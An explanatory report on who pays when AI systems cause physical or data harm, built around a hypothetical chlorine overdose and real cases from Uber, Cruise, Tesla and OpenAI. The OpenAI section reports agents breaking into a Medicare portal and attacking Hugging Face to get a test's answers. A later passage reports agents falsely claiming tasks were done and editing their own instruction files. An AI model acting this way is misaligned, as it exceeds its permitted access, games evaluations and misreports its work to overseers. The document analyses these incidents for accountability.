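Cities own many US water systems, and state law often shields public bodies from some claims. Harmed residents may then have to seek compensation from the private companies in the table.

### Defective products and the makers of parts

Residents can also sue over a defective product. The manufacturer may have to pay even if it took every reasonable care, because the claim depends on the product's condition. The defect may be a manufacturing error, a design flaw or a missing warning. However, Hyperdimensional notes that US law has long made software developers hard to sue, partly because software is intangible and its link to physical harm is difficult to prove.

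Companies that supply only a part have a further defence. Drowota (2001) explains it in *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation, et al*, a case from a microwave-oven factory in Memphis. Komatsu made the factory's metal presses, each with a light curtain that could stop the line. Another company, Orii, drew the line's layout to the factory's specifications. The layout placed a robot inside the last press's light curtain, so the line could run only with that curtain off. In 1996 a worker, McArthur Davis, reached between the curtain's inactive posts to remove a piece of scrap. A colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed Davis's hand.

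Orii settled. A federal court ruled for Komatsu, and an appeals court then asked the Tennessee Supreme Court how state law treats the makers of parts. Drowota, writing for the court, answered that a supplier is liable if its part is defective and causes the harm. A supplier of a sound part is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the design of the larger product, and the integration made that product defective and caused the harm. The court did not decide whether Komatsu had to pay.

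At the water works, the PLC vendor is in much the same position as Komatsu, because its controller could enforce a limit and someone else turned the limit off. The integrator's position is worse than Orii's, because the assistant could have run with the protections on.

The developer's liability depends on how closely it worked with the integrator. Under the rule Tennessee adopted, technical advice alone does not count as substantial participation, but designing a part specifically to perform within the larger product can. A developer that only sells access to a general model would probably have a good defence, and a stronger one than a developer whose engineers tuned a version for chlorine dosing.

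The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule* (2025) puts the burden of proving either exception on the injured person. It quotes a court's reasoning that suppliers of versatile goods such as chains and valves can't become experts in every product that might contain them. That reasoning is fair for valves, but the rule gives AI developers a reason not to help integrators test the connection, since helping may reduce the danger while increasing the developer's own exposure to lawsuits.

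Residents could still argue that the model itself was defective. The update might help them, because they could give the old and new versions the same request and show that only the new one sent 60. They would need the original input, the standing instructions and access to both versions, and would have to repeat the test many times.

According to Faegre Drinker's *A Component Part Supplier's Duty to Warn* (2021), a supplier must also warn about risks, but generally only those from its own part, although the US Supreme Court set a different rule for maritime asbestos claims in 2019. Under the general rule, a developer might have to warn that its model can garble numbers, but not that chlorine is dangerous.

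### Why utilities often owe little for an outage

The residents would be in a weaker position if the assistant had stopped the water instead of poisoning it. *Strauss v. Belle Realty Co* (Kaye, 1985) shows why. In July 1977, Con Edison's power system failed, leaving most of New York City without power for 25 hours. Julius Strauss, who was 77, had no running water because his building used an electric pump. He went to the basement for water and fell on the dark stairs.

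New York's highest court dismissed Strauss's claim against Con Edison, even though a jury in another case had already found the company grossly negligent, a more serious failing than ordinary carelessness. Strauss had a contract with Con Edison for electricity in his apartment, but his landlord had the contract for electricity on the stairs. Judge Kaye wrote that courts had to keep liability within controllable limits, since millions of people might otherwise sue over one blackout.

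The dissenting judge, Meyer, objected that this reasoning lets a company owe less as it injures more people. He wanted Con Edison to prove that the claims would cripple it, which the majority had not required, and pointed out that a utility can ask its regulator for a rate increase to spread the cost. A regulator might refuse, but the objection is still strong because an injured tenant has nobody to pass the cost on to.

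Customers also face limits, because a utility's tariff (the rate schedule and terms its regulator approves) can exclude some claims. Soto (2005), in *Armstrong v City of New York, Inc*, quotes a Con Edison clause that rules out liability for interruptions caused by the "ordinary negligence" of the company's staff. In that case, clammers blamed the 2003 blackout for a sewage spill that closed New Jersey's shellfish beds for more than two weeks. Soto did not need the clause to dismiss their claim against Con Edison, because they had no contract with the company and their losses were financial.

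This reasoning does not depend on what caused the outage, so an agent's mistake would probably not change the result in New York. Injured people might then sue the integrator or the developer, which no tariff protects. But courts may limit those claims too. Kaye cites an earlier case, *Beck v FMC Corp*, in which an explosion cut off a car plant's electricity and the workers could not recover a day's lost pay.

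An overdose differs from an outage because the water company delivered something harmful instead of failing to deliver water. The outage cases therefore protect the company less against claims by the 200 sick residents than they would against claims by a town that lost its water supply.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

European residents will soon have an easier route. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products whether or not they were careless. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (The original text said 9 December, but the EU corrected it in May.)

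A directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late in passing them. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in late summer that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken first steps and five had made no known public progress.

Software now counts as a product, even when it runs in the cloud. The integrator therefore counts as the manufacturer of the assistant, and the developer as the manufacturer of a component, the model. If the developer is outside the EU, residents can also claim against its importer or authorised representative. Free, open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

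According to the introduction to the European Union's directive, water is also a product. On that reading, the water company is a manufacturer too, and residents can claim for unsafe water without proving anything about the AI. The company delivers new water every day, so the new rules would apply to its water from 9 December even if the assistant was supplied before then. The dispute over which AI company was at fault would then be mainly between the companies.

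The PLC vendor is again the least exposed to liability. Under the directive, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely because its product makes one technically possible. An ordinary OPC UA port would therefore not make the vendor responsible for every assistant that someone connects to it.

### Updates and modifications

Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that a defect probably arose after they sold the product. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software or an update within their control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. The developer therefore can't avoid liability by showing that the old version worked, and neither can the integrator if it authorised the developer to change the model.

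As under the Machinery Regulation, a company that substantially modifies someone else's product and puts it back into service becomes its manufacturer. Unless product safety rules set another test, an unforeseen change counts as substantial only if it affects the danger as well as the product's performance, purpose or type. Disabling the shut-off could meet this test, because a protection system that can't act no longer serves its purpose. A firm that only installed the assistant could therefore become liable as the system's manufacturer.

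An older assistant stays under the previous rules, but Product Law Perspective (2026) notes that a later substantial modification or update can bring it under the new ones. A supplier that replaces the model in an old product should therefore check whether the change is substantial.

The developer could try two other defences. It could blame the integrator's design, for instance if the integrator's instructions gave the wrong scale for the setpoint. It could also argue that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. This depends on the most advanced knowledge available, not on what the developer knew. Extensive testing could reveal a mistake that occurs once in 100,000 commands, so the argument may fail. The directive's introduction also states that a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. Countries can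 restrict this second defence, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it.

### How the directive helps with proof

A resident still has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them. The main obstacle is that the companies hold the evidence, such as the model's version history and the record of who turned off the limits.

Once a resident has shown that a claim is plausible, the court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The company may have to compile its records into a new document, and the court can require the evidence to be easy to understand. If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

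The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. A pump that runs at full speed after a request for 0.6 mg/L looks like an obvious malfunction.

If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the resident only has to show that a defect, or its link to the illness, is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI works. The company can challenge any of these presumptions, for instance with logs showing that the assistant sent 0.6 and that a faulty pump caused the overdose. Good logs can therefore help a careful company as well as a resident.

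### Who can claim, and for what

Only people, not companies, can claim compensation under the directive, although an insurer that has paid an injured person can take over the claim. Covington (2025) notes that the new rules cover psychological harm and property damage of any amount.

| Loss after the overdose | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
| Medical bills and lost wages of residents who fell ill | Yes |
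| Medically recognised psychological injury | Yes |
| The family's aquarium fish | Yes, whatever their value |
| The workshop's dyed cloth | No, because the workshop used it only for business |
| The café's lost earnings | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| The water company's cost of flushing the pipes | No, because the claimant is a company |

National law decides whether residents also receive money for pain and suffering. Residents have three years to sue from when they should have known about the injury, the defect and the responsible company. The right to sue normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years for injuries that take a long time to appear.

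The workshop, the café and the water company can still sue under national negligence or contract law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made some of these claims easier by helping claimants obtain evidence and prove causation in cases based on fault. It withdrew the proposal in 2025.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari said the AI Act was enough. The AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI, but a business that loses money when a system fails, such as a café, needs a way to recover it. In Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says that several members see gaps in the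 protection of both people and businesses.

### When one company cannot pay

Suppose a court assigns 50% of the responsibility for the 10 million loss to the water company, 30% to the integrator and 20% to the developer. The integrator is a small, uninsured firm and goes bankrupt.

Under several liability, each company owes only its own share. Residents receive 5 million from the water company and 2 million from the developer. The missing 3 million is their loss:

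10 − 3 = 7 million

Under joint liability, residents can collect the full 10 million from any liable company that can pay. They could collect it all from the developer, which was only 20% responsible. The developer would then have to recover what it could from the other companies.

If the law spreads the integrator's share over the two remaining companies in proportion to their own shares, the final bills are:

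- water company: 10 × 50/70 ≈ 7.14 million
- developer: 10 × 20/70 ≈ 2.86 million

US states differ on whether injured people can recover their full damages from any liable company (joint liability) or only each company's share (several liability). The EU directive lets injured people hold all the liable companies jointly responsible, and a company can't reduce what it owes by pointing to another company's mistake. This protects residents if the integrator goes bankrupt, but a wealthy developer may attract claims because it can pay. Several liability avoids this but leaves residents with the risk that the integrator can't pay. They had no way of checking that risk, whereas the water company chose the integrator and could have asked for proof of insurance.

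### How contracts move the bill

Companies also divide losses in advance by contract. A liability cap limits what one company can recover from another, and an indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's loss. Suppose the water company has paid residents the full 10 million. If its contract caps the integrator's liability at a year's fees of 300,000, it can recover at most that amount under that contract, even if the integrator is solvent and largely to blame. If the integrator's contract with the developer has a cap of 20,000, the company that changed the model bears very little of the loss.

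An indemnity can shift the loss from the equipment vendor to the water company. If the water company promised to cover claims against the vendor, it would have to pay even if residents sued the vendor and won. A water company that signs a vendor's standard terms may therefore be agreeing to cover the losses of a much larger business.

Terms for AI agents can follow the same pattern. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan holds customers responsible for losses their AI agents cause. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, defends a similar allocation on theoretical grounds, arguing that the integrator decides whether to act on the model's answer and that the agent's owner has ultimate responsibility. This fits the disabled limits well but the update less well, because a downstream company can't check a change that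 nobody told it about.

Contracts between companies can't take away residents' rights under the EU directive. They can only determine who bears the cost after the residents have been paid. The directive specifically allows a manufacturer to agree in advance not to recover its costs from a small firm that supplied a defective software component.

Before signing, the water company should insist on notice of every model change, access to the logs after an accident and a higher liability cap for injuries than for ordinary service problems. Reed Smith likewise advises companies to settle who is responsible for safety updates and who must provide the information needed to defend a claim.

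### What insurance may leave out

Insurance can pay when a company can't, but only if the policy covers the accident. General liability policies commonly exclude pollution, and an insurer might argue that excess chlorine counts as pollution. Since January 2026, US insurers have also been able to exclude injury or damage arising from generative AI by adding standard clauses from Verisk, a company that drafts policy wording. These clauses are optional, so the water company has to check whether its own policy includes them.

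Cyber insurance may not cover the residents' illnesses, because nobody attacked the plant and such policies often exclude bodily injury. The integrator's professional liability policy may have a similar exclusion, so every company could be insured and still have no cover for these claims. Reed Smith recommends checking product liability, cyber and technology policies together, including their exclusions and the countries they cover.

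Insurers have good reason to be cautious when many plants use the same model. Suppose 30 towns each have a 1% chance per year of a 10 million loss. The total expected loss is 3 million a year. If the accidents are independent, the insurer can expect about one claim every three years. If one bad update would cause the loss in every town at once, the expected loss is still 3 million a year, but the insurer faces a 1% chance each year of owing 300 million. The insurer may charge much more for that risk or refuse to cover it.

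### Which rule makes companies more careful?

An example shows how fault and strict liability affect a company's choices. Suppose the assistant saves the water company 60,000 a year. Without a second chlorine analyser, the assistant has a 1% chance per year of causing a 10 million loss, so the expected harm is 100,000 a year. Adding the analyser would cost 50,000 a year and cut the chance to 0.2%, reducing the expected harm to 20,000 a year.

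The analyser prevents more harm than it costs, so a court should find a company that omits it careless. Under a fault rule, the company buys the analyser and keeps a net saving of 10,000 a year. Residents pay for the remaining 20,000 of expected harm, because the company took reasonable care and so is not liable.

Under strict liability, which here means that the company pays for every overdose, the company would also pay that 20,000. It would then lose 10,000 a year by using the assistant, so it would not connect it. Strict liability can therefore affect whether a company uses AI as well as how carefully it does so.

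Neither rule works well if the company is too poor to pay. If it has only 2 million in assets, its expected loss without the analyser is 1% of 2 million, or 20,000 a year. That is less than the analyser costs, so a company that considers only its own money would not buy one under either rule.

Compulsory insurance can encourage precautions if the premium reflects the risk. If an insurer charged 100,000 without the analyser and 20,000 with it, the company would have a reason to buy one. But insurers can only set such prices if they can estimate the chance of an overdose, and testing rarely provides a reliable figure for a language model. A flat premium would still guarantee payment, but companies would not get a lower premium for being careful.

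| Rule | What a resident must prove | Effect on care |
|---|---|---|
| Fault liability | Carelessness, injury and the link between them | Encourages precautions that a court can identify and judge |
| Strict product liability | A defect, injury and the link between them | Also makes companies count the harm that remains after reasonable care |
| Compulsory insurance | Whatever the liability rule behind it requires | Depends on premiums and on the insurer's safety conditions |

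Haykel (2025) discusses two other options in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*. Governments could offer companies immunity in exchange for measures such as outside audits and disclosure, or create a fund that compensates victims without deciding who was at fault. Immunity would encourage companies to share information, but the residents would go unpaid unless compensation came from another source. A fund would pay them quickly, and an annual charge on every connected plant could finance it. To encourage care, the charge would have to be lower for plants that keep their limits switched on.

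## Who has been held responsible in practice?

No court is known to have ruled on a case in which a language model harmed people through industrial equipment. The nearest cases involve an Uber test car, a Cruise robotaxi, Tesla's Autopilot and agents that OpenAI was testing. Two are still open, but all have produced enough evidence to trace a technical fault towards its legal consequences.

### Uber in Tempe: a second without braking

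On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that ran Uber's experimental driving software. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel to take over if the software made a mistake. In a 2019 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

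| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification alternates between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as unknown and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It recognises that a collision is likely and starts a one-second delay |
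| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alarm sounds and the car begins to slow gently |
| 0.02 | Vasquez takes the steering wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not identify that she was moving steadily across the road. Uber also hadn't designed the software to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk.

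Uber's engineers had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake hard for no reason. They relied on the safety driver to act in the meantime, but the alarm came only after the delay. When the delay began, the car was travelling at about 43 mph (19.2 m/s) and was roughly 22 metres from Herzberg. If it had braked at 7 m/s² from that moment, its speed at impact would have been

√(19.2² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 7.8 m/s

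or about 17 mph instead of 39. The real figure would have been somewhat higher, because brakes take a moment to reach full force.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which was independent of Uber's software. Uber disabled it whenever the test software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with the factory system on. In the simulations, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 variations and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three.

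The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction by a phone as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and failure to deal with the complacency that automation encourages. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one some months earlier, and its managers rarely checked the video from inside the cars.

In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. Uber settled with members of her family within two weeks. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. A grand jury charged Rafaela Vasquez, the car's safety driver, with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years' probation.

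### Cruise in San Francisco: an incomplete account

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but ran her over before it stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so it pulled over, as Cruise had programmed it to do after such a crash, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Cruise had treated the roadside as the safe place to stop and had not allowed for a person under the car.

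Cruise had video of the dragging by the next morning. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to review its response, found that staff had planned to play the video in meetings with regulators instead of describing the dragging themselves. Connection problems interrupted playback in some meetings, and staff did not mention the dragging. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA.

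| Date | Authority | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California DMV | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 penalty |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty and closer reporting |
| November 2024 | US Justice Department | $500,000 criminal fine for a false report, with prosecution deferred |

All three payments, about $2.1 million in total, were penalties for what Cruise had told the authorities or left out, not for the pull-over itself. The DMV did also cite safety when it suspended the permits. The woman reached a separate settlement, reportedly worth $8 million to $12 million.

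### Tesla in Key Largo: a jury divides the fault

In April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while reaching for a dropped phone. The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo survived with serious injuries. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was steering, but McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of speed. He testified that he had expected the car to brake for an obstacle anyway.

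McGee settled. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to him and 33% to Tesla. The law firm Hanson Bridgett gives the full compensation as $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla owes only its own share:

0.33 × (59 + 70) ≈ $42.6 million

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a company and deter others. Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60 million (Fortune, 2025).

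The trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to set the verdict aside, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla, lists the case as pending. The Chamber argues in its brief that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that were not standard. NetChoice, a technology trade group that joined the brief, says the jury judged a 2019 car by later industry standards. If so, that would be a serious error, because a company can only follow the standards of its time.

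Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible and stresses that the jury held McGee primarily responsible. The second point is weaker, because a company can deserve punishment for its own conduct even if someone else contributed more to the crash. Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the verdict thrown out or the punitive damages limited to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Based on Tesla's share of the compensation, that limit would be about $128 million. More than 80% of the judgment is punitive, so the appeal could remove most of the money without changing the division of fault.

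### OpenAI: agents that broke into data systems

The OpenAI incidents matter here because the agents chose their own methods. The incidents involved data systems, not physical plant, and there are no reports that they injured anyone.

OpenAI's researchers asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, to study medical spending. On 19 June 2026, the agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency and then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released in parliament, the agent found a way to make the server run commands without a password. It read parts of program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

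OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of past agent runs. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an address for tip-offs from the public. Nobody noticed the email until the following afternoon, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

The prime minister's department (PM&C), in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, called the timing and method of OpenAI's notice inadequate, but also found that the government's own procedures were not designed to identify such an incident. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government would ask whether anyone had committed an offence (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). In November he did not answer directly when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because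 it had broken no law.

In July, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face found that the agents were trying to obtain the test's answers and had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

California sued OpenAI on 16 November under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could carry out cyberattacks and behave unpredictably, removed safeguards for testing, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

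Blycha and colleagues distinguish between the kind of harm and its details. Under that distinction, the attack can be foreseeable even if the models are unpredictable.

OpenAI says California's suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It also points to the technical reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened, according to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). No court has yet tested California's allegations, and a court could accept that the problem is common and still find OpenAI's precautions inadequate.

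The state wants a court to order changes, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every proven violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total only 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000. They could be far higher if it counted each misled customer as a violation. For a company of OpenAI's size, the court-ordered changes could matter more than the penalties.

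### Does blame fall on the nearest person?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can take the blame, even with little control over what happened, while the technology and its makers keep their reputation. She compares this person to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash so that the passengers absorb less of the force.

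One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but a control-room light suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the closing signal had been sent, much as a read-back at the water works shows only that the setpoint arrived. Early accounts still put much of the blame on the operators.

The Uber case fits Elish's idea best. Vasquez was the only person convicted, although she had no say in the braking delay, the disabled factory system or the decision to have one person in the car. But she did have some control, since the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Her conviction is defensible, but it is harder to defend the lack of any criminal penalty for the people who made those design and staffing decisions.

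Cruise's car had no driver to blame, so the authorities dealt with the company. The Tesla verdict only partly supports Elish, because the jury put most of the fault on the driver but also ordered Tesla to pay a large sum. A jury that can divide fault by percentage can hold both the driver and the manufacturer responsible, whereas a prosecutor often has to choose between them.

In the OpenAI cases, the nearest actor was the software itself. Accounts of "rogue" agents can make a company seem uninvolved in its own experiment. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, rejected that view at a press conference. He said that OpenAI was responsible and that people could not "pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

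A control-room operator is more exposed to blame than any of these companies. If the chlorine assistant recommends 0.9 mg/L and the operator clicks "approve", the dose is recorded under the operator's name. An investigator who looks only at that approval will miss that the integrator chose to show only one sensor and the manager chose to expect an answer within 30 seconds.

### Can a machine leave nobody to blame?

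In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias starts from the common view that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know how it will behave and can control it. A learning machine's behaviour depends partly on what it learns after leaving the factory, so its maker and owner may be unable to predict or control some of its actions. Matthias argues that it would be unfair to hold either of them responsible for those actions. He concludes that society must give up such machines or accept a gap in responsibility.

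Most language models don't keep learning while people use them, but their behaviour depends on whatever text they process, so the argument can apply to them too.

The three car cases are a poor test of Matthias's argument, because their most important faults were human decisions. Engineers wrote the one-second delay into Uber's software, and others programmed Cruise's cars to pull over after a side impact. Tesla decided how to design and describe Autopilot. Somebody could have known about each decision and changed it.

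In the Medicare breach, nobody is known to have told the agent to break into anything, and a crime that requires intent is hard to prove when no person intended the act. The Australian government has accepted a recommendation to consider changing the criminal law. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes one option, a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that develops a harmful model and doesn't take reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

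The usual reply to Matthias is that designers and owners choose to take the risk. A company that can't predict a model's behavior but still gives it access to a pump fully controls that decision, so the unpredictability is a reason for more precautions and doesn't excuse the company. This reply fits the case of the disabled dosing limits better than that of the unannounced model update.

Burgess is more sympathetic to Matthias's concern. He warns against looking for a human scapegoat, because an agent's parts may have several owners and its decisions may not trace back to any one person. But he accepts that negligent policies for operating the agents could shift the blame back to people. At the water works, a court could ask who approved the assistant's access without explaining why the model chose a particular number.

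Some harmful agents may one day have no owner to sue. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) compares them with ships, which courts can seize when the owner is out of reach, and suggests that courts might similarly seize an agent's funds or "arrest" its software. None of the cases here needs this solution, because each involved an identifiable company. An infrastructure owner shouldn't need it either, and seizing a chlorine assistant that has no money wouldn't compensate anyone.

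These cases can't show that responsibility gaps are rare. They are well known because a prosecutor, regulator or injured person found someone to pursue. An accident where nobody seemed to be at fault would be less likely to reach court.

### Assigning responsibility before an accident

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to settle responsibility in advance. Before a self-driving car goes into use, a company, known as the "authorised self-driving entity", must take responsibility for how it drives. Regulators can fine the company, order it to correct a fault or withdraw the authorisation.

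A person who sits in the car while it drives itself is the "user-in-charge" and generally can't be prosecuted for how it drives, but still has duties such as insuring the car. If the car prompts the user to take over, the protection ends after a set transition period. A car with no such user needs a licensed operator to oversee its journeys.

The Act also makes it a crime for these companies to withhold safety information or give false information, and senior managers can be liable. It restricts marketing that could make drivers think a car can drive itself when it can't. Separate inspectors are to investigate accidents to learn from them, without assigning blame. The government planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

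The new rules would have made the biggest difference in a case like Cruise's, where a company would have been responsible for the journey and could have faced prosecution for leaving the dragging out of its account of the crash. They would not have protected the drivers in the other two cases, because Uber's car was a prototype under test and Autopilot was a driver-assistance system, so neither would have been an authorised self-driving car. The rules therefore don't protect people while they still have to watch an unproven system, and most language models in plants are now at that stage.

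An infrastructure owner can borrow part of the approach. Before connecting the chlorine assistant, the companies could name who is responsible for the model version, the permitted range, the alarms and any decision to switch off a protection. They could also agree that a control-room operator becomes responsible for the dose only after a clear warning and enough time to act, whereas Vasquez had two-tenths of a second. Such an agreement can stop a company from disciplining its staff unfairly, but unlike the Act, it can't protect staff from prosecution.

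### What a plant has to record

Each case turned on evidence that somebody could have deleted, overlooked or kept private.

| Case | Evidence that mattered | What it helped to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | Sensor log, video of the driver, records from a streaming service | The delay in braking and the driver's distraction |
| Cruise | Full video, internal messages, reports to regulators | The difference between what staff knew and what they reported |
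| Tesla | Data from the car's computer, Tesla's claims about Autopilot | What the car had detected and what a driver might expect of it |
| OpenAI | Agent logs, emails, its own count of incidents | When OpenAI knew, and what California says it should have foreseen |

Tesla said it could not find the data that mattered most to the plaintiffs' case, but an expert they hired recovered it from the car's computer. According to Fortune, Tesla said that it had made a mistake in not offering the evidence earlier and had not withheld it deliberately. The legal-services company Expert Institute reports that Tesla also complained that the plaintiffs had relied on irrelevant material, including other Autopilot crashes and Elon Musk's public statements. Whether or not the appeals court agrees with Tesla, a company should expect a jury to see evidence of what it promised as well as what its software did.

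California's complaint relies heavily on earlier warnings. The state alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents. The state also says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. A plant's log of refused commands could be used against its owner in the same way. If the PLC has blocked 12 dangerous doses and nobody investigated, the owner would have difficulty claiming that a thirteenth was unexpected.

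For the chlorine assistant, a useful record would include:

- the readings, documents and standing instructions the model received, and the model's version
- the exact command it sent, and each check that allowed or refused it
- the value read back from the PLC, and a separate measurement of the chlorine
- what the operator's screen showed, for how long, and how the operator responded
- who switched off or changed a protection, for what reason, and when it came back on
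- warnings from staff, suppliers and other plants, and what managers did about them

The model's own account can't replace any of this. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks probing agents that had email accounts and control of their own virtual computers. In several cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. One agent disabled its whole email program to protect a secret, without properly checking that the secret was gone. The agents could also edit their own memory and instruction files. A plant should therefore keep its log where the model can't change it.

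The clocks also have to be synchronized. The Uber investigation depended on events less than a second apart. If the PLC clock at the water works ran two minutes behind the assistant's, the log could show the dose changing before the operator approved it, and investigators might wrongly conclude that the assistant had acted without approval.

Records must also be kept much longer than the six months that the EU's AI Act requires for deployers' logs of high-risk systems. Vasquez pleaded guilty more than five years after the crash, and the Tesla jury gave its verdict more than six years after the crash in that case. Storage is rarely a problem. At 20 commands a day and one megabyte for each complete record, the water works would collect about 7.3 gigabytes a year, or 73 in ten years, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Access is harder to secure if the prompts and model versions are on a supplier's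 servers, so the owner should have its own copy.

Detailed records can feel like surveillance to control room staff, and a company could use the records to blame them. That risk is greatest if the log covers every click by the operator but not the decisions of managers, integrators and suppliers. If investigators of an overdose had only that log, they would see who gave approval at 2:14 a.m. but not who had switched off the dose limit months earlier.
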